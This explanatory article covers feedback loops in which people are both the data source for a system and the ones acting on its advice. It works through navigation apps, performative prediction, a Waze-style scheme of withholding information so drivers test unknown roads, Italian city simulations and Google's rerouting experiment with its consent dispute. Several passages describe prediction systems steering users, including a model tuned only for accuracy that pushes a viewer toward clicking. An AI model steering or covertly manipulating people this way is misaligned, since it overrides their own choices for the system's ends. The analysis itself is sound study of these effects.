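# When the people an AI system serves are also its sensors and its training data

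## How users come to be a system's data source

Some computer systems get their information about the world from the people who act on their advice. Navigation apps are the most familiar example, but recommendation feeds, public reporting apps and chatbots that learn from their users' ratings work in much the same way. When a driver uses Google Maps, the phone sends its position and speed to Google, which combines them with readings from other phones on the same roads and updates the traffic map. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that the software then compares live speeds with the usual pattern for the hour. One Californian freeway, for example, runs at 65 miles an hour early in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. If the software forecasts a jam half an hour ahead, it moves the driver to another route.

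When the driver turns off, the road where the jam was expected has one car fewer and the detour has one more, and the phone starts reporting the speed of traffic on the detour. One car has little effect on traffic, but people were driving more than a billion kilometres a day with the app in 2020, and drivers with the same start and destination get similar advice.

A navigation system observes its users, estimates road conditions from what they do, and advises them based on that estimate. The users' actions then change the road conditions, so the system's next observations partly reflect its earlier advice. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) traces this feedback loop through social media, online shops, navigation and generative AI. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system makes suggestions, and those suggestions influence the users' next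 choices.

A person in the driver's position both supplies the system's data and acts on its outputs. In *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009), Google told drivers that it would combine their speeds and send them the result for free, and it used the word "crowdsourcing". That word describes the drivers' contribution but not their use of the result. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. This was ordinary crowdsourcing, because the workers had no use for the tags and did nothing differently because of them. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues use engineering terms for this difference in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023): a closed-loop system takes its output back in as input, and an open-loop system does not.

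A closed loop creates a dual role only if the source of the data has a stake in the outcome. The thermometer in a thermostat is part of a closed loop, since its reading switches on the heating and the heating changes its next reading, but it has no stake in the temperature that could bias its readings. A driver wants to reach a destination and may also want to keep traffic off a quiet street. What users send in is therefore evidence and sometimes also a request. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer can be both evidence that the answer was good and a request for more like it.

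Chatbots developed their version of the loop through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Training aims to increase a number called the reward signal, which developers compute from ratings, users' behaviour or automatic checks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a 2025 update. This made ordinary users a source of data for the system, as the drivers are for theirs.

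### What the loop does to the data

Selection distortion occurs when a system lacks data from the places it sends nobody. A road off the recommended routes carries few phones, and according to Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts*, forecasts for roads with few live signals rely more on historical data. If roadworks on such a road ended last week, the estimate may still reflect them, and the app may keep sending drivers elsewhere, so it gets no phone data to correct the estimate. Pagan and colleagues point out that a bank has the same problem, because it learns who repays only among the people it lent to. Users can also drop out of the data by leaving. Non-native speakers who get poor service from a voice assistant may stop using it, and its later training data then come from native speakers, which can make the service even worse for everyone else.

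When data do arrive, the system's advice may have changed what they measure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence the outcome they predict because people act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd driving home from a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, the navigation app finds that a small country road is faster, and enough drivers take the country road to jam it. The forecast was correct when the app made it, but drivers made it wrong by following it, without anyone trying to fool the app.

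A traffic forecast tends to make itself wrong in this way, but other predictions help cause the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a hospital model that rates a patient as likely to die. Doctors who trust the rating may withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the prediction appears correct in the records.

Recycled labels are human judgments that the system's suggestions have already shaped and that developers then use to train or check the system. In the tagging experiment, five workers judged each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama. Schroeder and colleagues found that the suggestions did not make workers faster but did make them more confident. Workers adopted the suggestions so readily that the overall distribution of labels changed. When the researchers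 then graded the language models against the assisted labels, the models scored significantly better than they had against the unaided ones, because the labels had shifted towards the models' answers. The assisted labels were not necessarily wrong, since these were matters of interpretation on which even unaided workers often disagreed. But a developer who saw only the higher score would have attributed it to the models' skill.

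Sometimes a model's outputs become training data without passing through a human. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models a training set that grows each round by some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the previous version of the model. Retraining on the growing set made image classifiers both more accurate and more biased, so rising accuracy does not guarantee that the loop is harmless.

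Researchers have trouble measuring any of this from outside. *Social Physics* (2026) observes that navigation systems, marketplaces and chatbots intervene in people's behaviour on a huge scale, often with no untreated control group. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the available data also typically record what users chose but not the recommendations they had just seen. Without those recommendations, an analyst cannot separate what users wanted from what the system showed them.

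### Who can manipulate whom

A user who knows that the system acts on what users tell it has a reason to give it false information. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient about to leave hospital who has heard that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care. The patient exaggerates their symptoms at the discharge interview, the model raises its risk estimate, and the patient gets the extra care. If follow-up places are scarce, someone who has real symptoms and describes them honestly may go without.

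The system also influences its users. A search engine chooses which result to put first, and people tend to click the first result. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes experiments in which consistently ranking the first result lower distorted its traffic by as much as 66 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, in which a company finds out what its users do and predicts it. Steering changes what users do, which can make them easier to predict or more profitable. They point out that because predictions have consequences, the firm can use its predictor to influence users, and users can push back through the data they supply.

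Steering can happen without intent, unlike deceit by a user, which normally requires it. If people become more predictable when steered, a system that developers tune only for accuracy can end up steering them. The theory of performative prediction explains how this happens, and a road is the easiest example to start with.

### When retraining settles

Suppose an app publishes one travel time for Mill Lane every morning, and drivers avoid the road when the figure is high. Suppose also that the trip actually takes 50 minutes minus half the published time. On the first day the app publishes 20 minutes, many drivers take the road, and the trip takes 40. The developers retrain, which here just means publishing the last measurement, so the next figure is 40. Some drivers stay away and the trip takes 30. The next two trips take 35 and 32.5 minutes. The gap between the published and actual times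 halves each day, and the published time settles near 33.3 minutes, where it matches the actual time.

Drivers on Harbour Road react more strongly to the published time. The true time there is 80 minutes minus one and a half times the published time. Starting from 30 minutes, retraining gives 35, then 27.5, then 38.75, with the swings growing each round. In practice, the figures would soon hit some physical limit, such as the time the trip takes on an empty road. A forecast of 32 minutes would be correct, since the trip takes 32 minutes when that time is published. Retraining moves the forecast away from 32 because each error is one and a half times the size of the last.

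Perdomo and colleagues proved the general rule. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model. Three numbers decide the matter:

- ε, the sensitivity, caps how far the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. The shift is an "earth mover's distance", roughly the work of reshaping one heap of probability into another.
- β caps how quickly the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors) can change.
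- γ is the least amount by which the loss must curve upward around its minimum.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single model, and each round cuts the remaining distance to at most εβ/γ of what it was. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are both 2, so the slope of the response to the published figure must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. The slope is 0.5 for Mill Lane and 1.5 for Harbour Road, so only Mill Lane meets the condition. None of the conditions can be dropped, because with any one of them removed, Perdomo and colleagues could construct a case in which retraining never settles.

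The response gets steeper as more drivers use the app. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a service with millions of users moves traffic more than a small rival does, so an app could start below the threshold and cross it as it grows. For a road like Harbour Road, a simple remedy is to move the published time only halfway towards each new measurement. Starting from 30, it then goes to 32.5, then to about 31.9, and closes in on 32. Halving the step would not help where a higher forecast raises the outcome with a slope above 1, because each step would still move the forecast further from the value at which the two match.

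Each road has at least one forecast that comes true. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast must equal the outcome it causes if the outcome stays within a bounded range and varies continuously with the forecast. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

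When people act on a forecast, they can make it false. An example in Perdomo and colleagues can be read as a forecast of whether a road will jam. If the published chance of a jam is one half or more, everyone stays away and the road is clear. If it is lower, everyone comes and the road jams. No forecast comes true, and a model retrained on each outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

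Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, consider such jumps ordinary. Doctors who treat every patient above a fixed risk score produce one, and they call the older requirement of a weak and smooth response "patently false in practice". They propose choosing at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the mixture produced. For convex losses, such as squared error, their algorithm finds a stable mixture to any chosen precision, however people respond. It also needs few releases of new models, which matters to a platform that can deploy only a few dozen a year. For the jamming road, the mixture amounts to a coin toss between publishing one half and publishing a slightly lower number. The road then jams on half the days, and no fixed forecast would have done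 noticeably better on that record. These forecasts would tell a driver almost nothing, however, so this kind of stability is a rather weak goal.

A more direct approach is to make the advice an input to the forecast. *Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* (2026) does this with a model that estimates total travel time from vehicles' route choices, so a planner can compare routings before trying them on real traffic.

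### Settled, accurate and still worse

A forecast or model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any candidate on the data that its own use produces, as 33.3 does on Mill Lane. Retraining on that data returns the same model. Finding the *performatively optimal* model would require scoring every candidate on the data that its own use would produce, then choosing the one with the lowest loss. The stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with the example of a biased coin.

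Suppose the coin flip in the formula stands for whether a viewer clicks on a video. The viewer clicks with a probability of 0.7 when the model's prediction is a neutral 0.5. Every 0.1 added to the prediction raises the true probability by 0.02, because the platform displays the video more prominently. The stable model predicts 0.75, and the viewer does click 75 percent of the time. The optimal model predicts about 0.83, while the true probability is about 0.77. Its prediction is too high, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the click more certain and so easier to predict. The model therefore steers the viewer even though it was optimized only to reduce error.

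Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie near each other when the loss is well behaved and the response is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that a stable model can still be the worst one available. In a version of their counterexample, the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the outcome, and the outcome is 0.75θ. Retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on towards 0. Each round lowers the loss on the data in hand, but the loss on the data that each model goes on to produce rises from −0.25 towards 0, its maximum. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed and cannot tell whether the ideas would hold up outside.

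All of these losses measure the forecaster's error, but drivers care about how long the trip takes. In the concert example, suppose the main road home always takes 40 minutes, while the country road takes 10 minutes when empty and 40 when everybody is on it, rising evenly in between. The country road is quicker as long as anyone is on the main road, so the app keeps recommending it until the whole crowd is there and both routes take 40 minutes. The app's forecast of 40 minutes for each route is then exactly right, and no driver can gain by switching.

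If the app instead sends half the crowd each way, the country road takes 25 minutes and the main road 40, an average of 32.5. If the halves swap after every concert, each driver averages 32.5 minutes in the long run, which is 7.5 minutes less per night than with the accurate forecast. The app's error was already zero, so its error figures would not have prompted the change. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) uses the phrase "self-validating lock-in" for a routing system that looks good because it has shaped the traffic that confirms its measurements.

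An app's advice can also harm people who never use it. Pedreschi and colleagues recount how, in 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways into the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways.

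## Navigation apps that measure traffic through the drivers they direct

To send drivers down a side street, as several apps did in Leonia, an app needs an estimate of how long the street takes to drive. Waze and Google Maps get that estimate from phones in moving cars. They calculate each phone's speed from two positions and the time between them, then average the speeds of the phones on each stretch of road. At an average of 36 kilometres an hour, a 600-metre stretch takes one minute, and adding up the stretches gives the time for a route. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated the next step, choosing a route, for Salt Lake City. They got the plausible routes between two points from Google Maps, added up the latest times for the segments of each route, and chose the route with the smallest total. They updated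 the segment times every ten minutes, so the simulation could still send a driver into a jam that had formed since the last update.

Drivers supply this data by driving. When Waze came to the United States in 2009, its software also used their movements to draw and correct the street map, AFP reported in *Waze turning road warriors into map builders* (2009). Chief executive Noam Bardin's answer to anyone who knew a better route was "fine, drive it and you've taught us". Drivers who choose their own routes are especially useful to the app because their phones send data from roads it would not have chosen.

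Speeds do not show why traffic is slow, and they may not reveal a hazard such as a ladder in the road until a driver hits it. The apps therefore also take reports from drivers. In *New ways to report driving incidents on Google Maps*, Tseng (2019) announced that iPhone users could now report crashes, speed traps and slowdowns, as Android users already could. Google added categories for construction, lane closures, disabled vehicles and objects on the road at the same time. According to 9to5Google, Google Maps began showing Waze users' reports in late 2024, so a single report can now reach drivers on both apps.

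### Reports that outlast the hazard

A crash report becomes false once a tow truck has cleared the road, but by then the driver who sent it is miles away. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, explains that Google Maps usually asks users to confirm that the hazard exists and removes the report if nobody does.

Removing a hazard report when no driver confirms it treats silence as evidence that the hazard has gone. That is reasonable on a motorway, where hundreds of users pass within minutes and some of them would probably confirm a real obstruction. On a country lane, silence may only mean that no user has passed. If reports expired after half an hour and one user drove down the lane every two hours, a fallen tree would usually vanish from the map while it still lay across the road. A longer limit would keep the tree on the map, but on busy roads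 it would also keep crashes that were cleared long ago. A sensible limit would therefore depend on how many users pass, which an app can count.

In October 2026 alerts stopped expiring properly across much of the American Midwest. Users in Chicago and elsewhere complained that alerts were staying up for hours or even days, and McNeal noticed many around Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City as well. The fault affected both the phone app and the website, and he suspected Google's servers. When reports no longer disappear for lack of confirmation, a driver looking at a dozen crash symbols cannot tell which crash happened five minutes ago, so the old reports make the new ones less useful too. McNeal describes confusion among users but no mass detours.

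A false road closure does more damage, because it changes the route. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 in Perthshire as closed and sent drivers down a single-lane road through villages. Drivers met oncoming traffic, and some had to reverse to get out. Google said it had fixed the fault, but users were still reporting trouble days later.

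Something similar happened in Germany on the Ascension Day holiday in May 2025. Google Maps showed red dots on motorways around Hamburg, Berlin and Frankfurt, marking closures that police in several places could not confirm, according to CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed*. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* reports that drivers looking for other routes then caused traffic jams.

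Phones moving at full speed along a motorway marked as closed are good evidence that it is open. But the app routes its users away from roads it marks as closed, so fewer phones are there to provide that evidence. It then has to come from people who ignore the app or do not use it for directions, or from outside, as it did when reporters telephoned the German police.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that last

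A false closure is an extreme case of selection distortion, in which an app lacks data on certain roads because it sends nobody to them. If the app's estimate of travel time on a road is too low, the app sends drivers there, their phones report the delay, and the estimate rises. If the estimate is too high, the app sends nobody there and gets no data to correct it. Overestimates therefore last longer than underestimates, even if the app makes both equally often at first.

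The same gap affects safety information. Waze warns drivers about roads with a history of crashes, but Waze's *Get alerts on roads with a history of crashes* cautions that this history is based on user reports, so the app may miss a crash that no user reported. A dangerous road with few Waze users can therefore look the same in the app as a safe one.

One remedy for missing data on a route is to send a driver down it. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) cites an admission by Waze's president and co-founder that the app sometimes recommended a route because it had no information about it. The driver's phone then supplied the missing data for later drivers. The company had to be careful about how often it did this, since drivers who kept getting bad routes would stop using the app. Kremer and colleagues worked out how much of this exploration an app can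 get from drivers who care only about their own trip.

### How to get a driver to try an unknown road

In the model, people arrive one at a time, and each chooses once between two options of unknown quality. They know the odds for each option and their own place in the queue, but only the app has the results of earlier choices. The app commits to a rule for turning those results into advice, and everybody knows the rule.

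Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and each road's travel time is set once and is the same for every driver. Road A takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal chance, an average of 30. Road B takes 10 or 60 minutes with equal chance, an average of 35. The first driver takes A because its average is shorter.

If the app then publishes A's time, the second driver compares it with B's average of 35 minutes. If A took 40 minutes, the second driver tries B. If A took 20, the second driver and everyone afterwards take A, and they never learn how long B would have taken, though there is a 50% chance it would have been only 10 minutes.

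Now suppose that the app only names a road. It recommends B whenever A took 40 minutes, and one time in three when A took 20. The second driver therefore hears "B" with a probability of 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. In three quarters of those cases A took 40 minutes, and in the remaining quarter it took 20. For a driver who has just heard "B", A's expected time is

¾ × 40 + ¼ × 20 = 35 minutes,

which is also B's expected time. Obeying is no worse than disobeying. A driver who hears "A" can work out that A took 20 minutes and has no reason to switch. One time in three is also the most the app can manage here, because if it recommended B more often after a 20-minute trip on A, a driver who heard "B" would do better to ignore it.

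The app can use the third driver to test B in every remaining case. If the second driver has already found that B is faster, the third driver saves 30 minutes with a probability of 1/4 and 10 minutes with a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3 minutes on average. In the cases where B is still untested, A took 20 minutes, and trying B adds an expected 15 minutes. These cases have a probability of 1/3, so the average loss is 5 minutes. The third driver can't tell whether a recommendation is proven or an experiment, but following it is worthwhile because the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Kremer and colleagues show that, in general, people will follow advice to try something if their expected gain from earlier tests is at least as large as their expected loss from being the first to test it.

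The expected travel times, in minutes, come out as follows.

| Driver | App publishes every time | App only recommends a road |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 27.5 | 30 |
| Third | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Fourth and later | 22.5 | 20 |

The second and third drivers together lose about 6.7 minutes compared with full disclosure, and each later driver gains 2.5 minutes, so the scheme saves time overall once six drivers have made the trip. On a road with thousands of drivers a day, the time lost to testing is trivial. Kremer and colleagues proved more generally that the number of people who may have to experiment has a limit that does not depend on how many people use the app. The average loss per person, compared with an app that could force people to obey, therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

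The scheme works only because the app withholds what it has learned. A driver who saw that A took 20 minutes would refuse to try B, which would end the experiment. The app gives no false information about either road, and a driver who knows the rule knows that the advice may be an experiment. But the app sometimes recommends a road that it expects to take 15 minutes longer than the alternative, and the driver cannot tell when this is happening. An app that shows estimated times for several routes side by side reveals the information that the scheme has to hide, and a commuter who drove on A yesterday already has it.

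Withholding information cannot help when A is always faster than B's average of 35 minutes. If A took either 20 or 34 minutes, for example, no driver would have a reason to follow a first recommendation of B, however the app worded it. Persuasion gets easier when drivers do not know their place in the queue. A driver with no idea of it is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, among the few who test or the many who benefit, and so would accept whatever rule is best for the average driver. Kremer and colleagues consider a case in between, in which drivers know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. The less precisely drivers know their position, the closer the app can get to the best possible result.

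### When drivers also slow each other down

In this example, one driver's choice has no effect on another's travel time, which is unrealistic for a busy road. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze*, by Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim, examines withholding information in a model with congestion. The app in this model already has the formula for how much each road slows down as cars are added, so it has nothing to explore. The drivers don't have the formula, and the app's task is to spread them across the roads using only advice that each of them would willingly follow.

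They measure inefficiency by the *price of anarchy*, which is the total travel time when all drivers choose selfishly, divided by the lowest total that any allocation could achieve. In the concert example, everyone had a 40-minute trip when an even split would have averaged 32.5 minutes, a ratio of about 1.23. For two parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, the ratio can reach 4/3. Vasserman and colleagues proved that advice from a better-informed app lowers this worst case to 8/7. As the number of parallel roads grows, the worst case with advice rises back toward 4/3.

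Congestion can also interfere with exploration. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (2020) models a safe road, a risky road and drivers who think ahead. If the drivers told to stay off the risky road gain too little by obeying, they may switch to it anyway. The extra traffic then reduces the reward that was meant to make the experiment worthwhile for the drivers sent to try the road. The paper still finds a recommendation scheme that drivers will obey and that leaves them better off overall than full information would.

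Li and Duan (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, estimated how much an app loses by never exploring on purpose. They modelled one road with a predictable travel time beside several whose conditions change. The app in their model always picks the currently shortest route, as they assume Google Maps and Waze do. It sends far too few drivers to the uncertain roads, and in the worst case long-run travel time is more than twice the lowest achievable. Their remedy again relies on secrecy: the app hides all information from one group of drivers and gives the others partly random recommendations. A 2025 sequel, *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, shows that the app explores too little when it has strong reason to suspect a hazard. That fits the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates, since the roads believed to be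 worst get the fewest drivers who could correct that belief.

### Three Italian cities, from no users to all

As more drivers follow an app, fewer choose other roads on their own. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated this for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took the demand for trips from GPS records of private cars and the road network from OpenStreetMap, a public map. They then got routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and ran the trips in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with queues at traffic lights and slowdowns in dense traffic.

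For each service, the researchers raised the share of drivers who follow it from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and ran each step ten times with different randomly chosen followers. The other drivers took an imperfect version of the fastest route. To mimic people with a rough knowledge of the city, the simulator chose this route after multiplying the expected time on each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5. The fall in diversity could partly reflect how erratic these drivers are, but the results held up when the researchers changed the upper limit to 3 or 7.

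They measured route diversity by counting the road segments that at least one car used. At low adoption, diversity rose by at most about 1 percent, presumably because the apps showed some drivers roads they would not have found. It fell once adoption passed a threshold between 25 and 50 percent, depending on the city and the service. Compared with no adoption, having every driver follow the same service reduced diversity by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 10 to 14 percent in Rome and 4 to 7 percent in Milan. Mixing several services gave similar results because their recommendations overlap heavily.

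No phone reports from a segment where nobody is driving, so the fall of up to 14 percent is also a fall in the number of streets that an app could observe during that hour. Cornacchia and colleagues do not examine how this would affect the next day's advice. The services in their study based recommendations on typical traffic for the time of day, not on the simulated jams.

Emissions depended on how crowded the roads were. In light traffic, following an app mostly reduced carbon dioxide per vehicle, by 2 to 5 percent in Florence and 7 to 11 percent in Milan at full adoption, though Google Maps and two other services raised it slightly in Rome. In heavy traffic, the first followers brought emissions down, and what later followers did varied by city:

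- In Florence the saving was largest with 70 to 80 percent of drivers following, and shrank after that.
- In Milan it kept growing for Google Maps and the TomTom services, reaching 19 to 22 percent at full adoption, while for Mapbox and Bing Maps it peaked at about 12 percent, with 60 to 70 percent of drivers following.
- In Rome the best share was 20 percent for Bing Maps and 40 percent for Google Maps. At higher adoption, emissions climbed above their level with no followers, by as much as 9 percent for Bing Maps and 2 percent for Google Maps.

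The difference seems to lie in which roads the apps favour. In Florence they moved traffic onto an arterial road with spare capacity, and the savings levelled off as it filled up. In Rome they moved it onto main roads that were already busy. A simpler experiment on an artificial grid of identical streets supports this explanation by showing that concentrating traffic does little harm until streams of cars obstruct each other. When all cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling even as routes became less diverse, but the savings levelled off when a second stream of cars crossed the first.

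TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel against time, followed much the same pattern as the other services. A route that saves fuel for one car can stop saving fuel when thousands of cars take it.

### Why Google's simulation found savings

Arora and colleagues had earlier reached a result more favourable to Google Maps. They also used SUMO, to simulate a day in December 2020 in Salt Lake City, with between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, cars took routes that people had driven, according to the location histories of Google users who had opted in. In the comparison, the simulation gave some cars the fastest route at the moment of departure, matching the number of these cars to the number of navigation requests on Google Maps. Their travel time fell by an average of 6.5 percent and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent. Among those whose route changed, the reductions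 were 12.5 and 3.4 percent.

The figures cover only the cars that received the new routes. They leave out any effect those cars had on other traffic, whether by slowing the roads they joined or speeding up the roads they left. Cornacchia and colleagues averaged emissions over every vehicle. The Salt Lake City study also considered only the existing share of users, on a day when the pandemic had thinned the traffic. The Italian simulations mostly found savings too when traffic was light or few drivers followed the routes, so the two sets of results are compatible. In Rome, however, emissions eventually rose as more drivers followed the routes, and Google's simulation did not test higher shares of users.

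Arora and colleagues expected the savings to grow as congestion returned. The Italian results make that plausible for a city like Milan but doubtful for one like Rome, at least if most drivers follow an app. Live traffic data may change those results. The Salt Lake City routes responded to simulated traffic every ten minutes, which would steer later drivers away from a road that had filled up. Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that a live feedback loop would instead make the concentration worse, so that their Italian results understate it. Up-to-date speeds could also spread drivers out, and their simulation can't show which would happen because its routes could not respond to traffic.

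They also assume that each service looks for the best route for the person asking and does not coordinate drivers to benefit the whole city. They reason that a navigation company can neither make drivers follow a slower route nor reliably predict how many would.

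## Google's rerouting experiment in ten American cities

A driver who joins a busy road slows the other cars, but an app that looks for that driver's fastest route counts only that driver's time. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, and a simplified version of his example is now standard.

Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two roads. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, so 30 minutes with 50 drivers and 60 with all 100. The second road is never slower than the first and is usually faster, so all 100 drivers take it and spend 60 minutes each. With 50 on each road, the average would be 45 minutes, but any driver on the first road could then switch and arrive in 30.6 minutes. Switching would save that driver 29.4 minutes but add 0.6 minutes to the trip of each of the 50 drivers already on the second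 road, or 30 minutes in total.

The even split is the *system optimum*, the allocation that is best in total for everyone affected. Each extra driver on the second road delays every other driver there by 0.6 minutes. An app could reach the even split by adding the total of those delays to the road's travel time. It would then count 1.2 minutes per driver instead of 0.6, and would stop sending cars there once the road had 50. A toll could do the same, but a toll is unnecessary as long as drivers follow the app's advice.

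| Drivers on the first road | Minutes on the second road | Average for all 100 | What one driver on the first road would save by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – |
| 2 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 54 | 54.6 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 30 | 45 | 29.4 |

Diverting the first two drivers saves the other 98 almost two hours in total. The two diverted drivers still take 60 minutes, the same as if everyone had used the second road, and either would save only about half a minute by going back. At the even split, a diverted driver would save almost half an hour by going back, and few who knew that would stay. The earliest diversions therefore require the smallest sacrifice and bring the most benefit per diverted driver. Real road networks seem to behave similarly. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (2016), Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central routing scheme that gave varying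 weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough for significant savings.

### Alternating days

Google tested a small diversion of real traffic in ten large American cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the experiment, which was published in *Nature Cities* as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments with a history of congestion. They then raised the penalty that Google Maps assigned to driving through those segments, so that the app preferred an alternative if one had a similar travel time and used similar types of road. This changed the recommended route for under 2 percent of the trips they observed.

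For six months the researchers alternated daily between the altered routing and the usual one, applying each day's version to the whole city. Picking individual trips at random would have been misleading. In Pigou's example with two drivers diverted, the diverted drivers take 60 minutes and the rest take 58.8, so a comparison of trips would make rerouting look harmful even though it shortened 98 of them. A comparison of whole days includes the benefit to the drivers who were not diverted.

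The design has weaknesses. Someone who discovers a good alternative on a treatment day may use it again on a control day, which would make the measured effect too small. Daily switching also cannot show what would happen if Google made the change permanent. A faster highway might attract people who now travel at other times or take the train, but they would need more than a day to notice. The ten cities were also not a random sample, since the researchers chose them partly for their congestion.

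### A gain of seconds

Arora and Kreidieh report that speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2 percent and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent in the morning and afternoon peaks. The estimates for this larger set were less certain but still positive. In Atlanta, the rerouting moved cars from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which took only a small share of the extra traffic.

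Interia's *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach*, an article on a Polish news portal, reports that speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 4.6 percent in Los Angeles and 3.3 percent in Atlanta, and that the average time of whole trips fell by 0.7 percent. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, applies the same 0.7 percent only to cars in the highly congested areas, which fits the other results better. If speeds on all affected roads rose by only 0.35 percent, travel times across the city can hardly have fallen by twice as much. But a driver who spends a third of a trip on targeted segments, at 2 percent higher speed, would save roughly 0.7 percent of the trip time, or 13 seconds on a half-hour trip.

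Users of ordinary navigation saved 6.5 percent of their travel time in the Salt Lake City simulation by Arora and colleagues. The gains from the rerouting experiment were much smaller, but they also went to drivers who had no app open.

The fuel savings are harder to quantify. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year, while Roepel gives a figure of about 1,000 tons per city. Both figures are extrapolated from small changes in fuel consumption rates and depend on those changes persisting.

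### What the rerouted drivers lost

Much of the press coverage was about the drivers the app had rerouted. Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, wrote for the conservative site RedState that some of them had been on "slower routes". The Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, in *Googlova navigacija vas nalašč pelje po počasnejši poti*, likened Google to a silicon god choosing whom to sacrifice. Roepel described longer routes but equal travel times, which is possible because a longer road can be just as quick.

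Arora and Kreidieh give no figure for the time that rerouted drivers lost. The most specific account is Interia's description of San Francisco, where the app moved some drivers from the US 101 highway to Interstate 280. Drivers who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, and those who moved noticed almost no loss.

One would also expect a small loss from this method. If the app normally recommends the route it estimates to be fastest, any replacement will have an estimated travel time that is no shorter, and often a little longer. Requiring a similar travel time limits the difference, though "similar" could mean within half a minute or within three minutes.

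The speed figures cannot show whether some drivers lost time, because a driver on a longer route can go faster and still arrive later. A 10-kilometre trip at 40 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes, and a 13-kilometre detour at 50 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds longer. Average trip times cannot show this either, because small gains for many drivers can hide losses for a few.

The size of the loss also depends on what the trip is compared with. In Pigou's example, the two diverted drivers lose time compared with the trip they could have had while others stayed away, but not compared with the day before, when everyone was on the second road. A rerouted driver in San Francisco could likewise have arrived at the usual time and still have been slower than the drivers on US 101 that day. So "slower" is probably accurate for many diverted trips, but "the long way" suggests a much bigger sacrifice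 than the San Francisco account supports.

### The dispute over consent

Arora and Kreidieh do not mention telling drivers about the experiment, asking an ethics board to review it or consulting the ten cities, though Google may have done any of these things. American federal rules on research with human subjects mainly cover studies that federal agencies fund or conduct, so a company that tests its own product at its own expense usually doesn't need an outside board's approval. Universities often apply broader rules to their own staff, and the collaborators included Alexandre Bayen, a traffic researcher at Berkeley.

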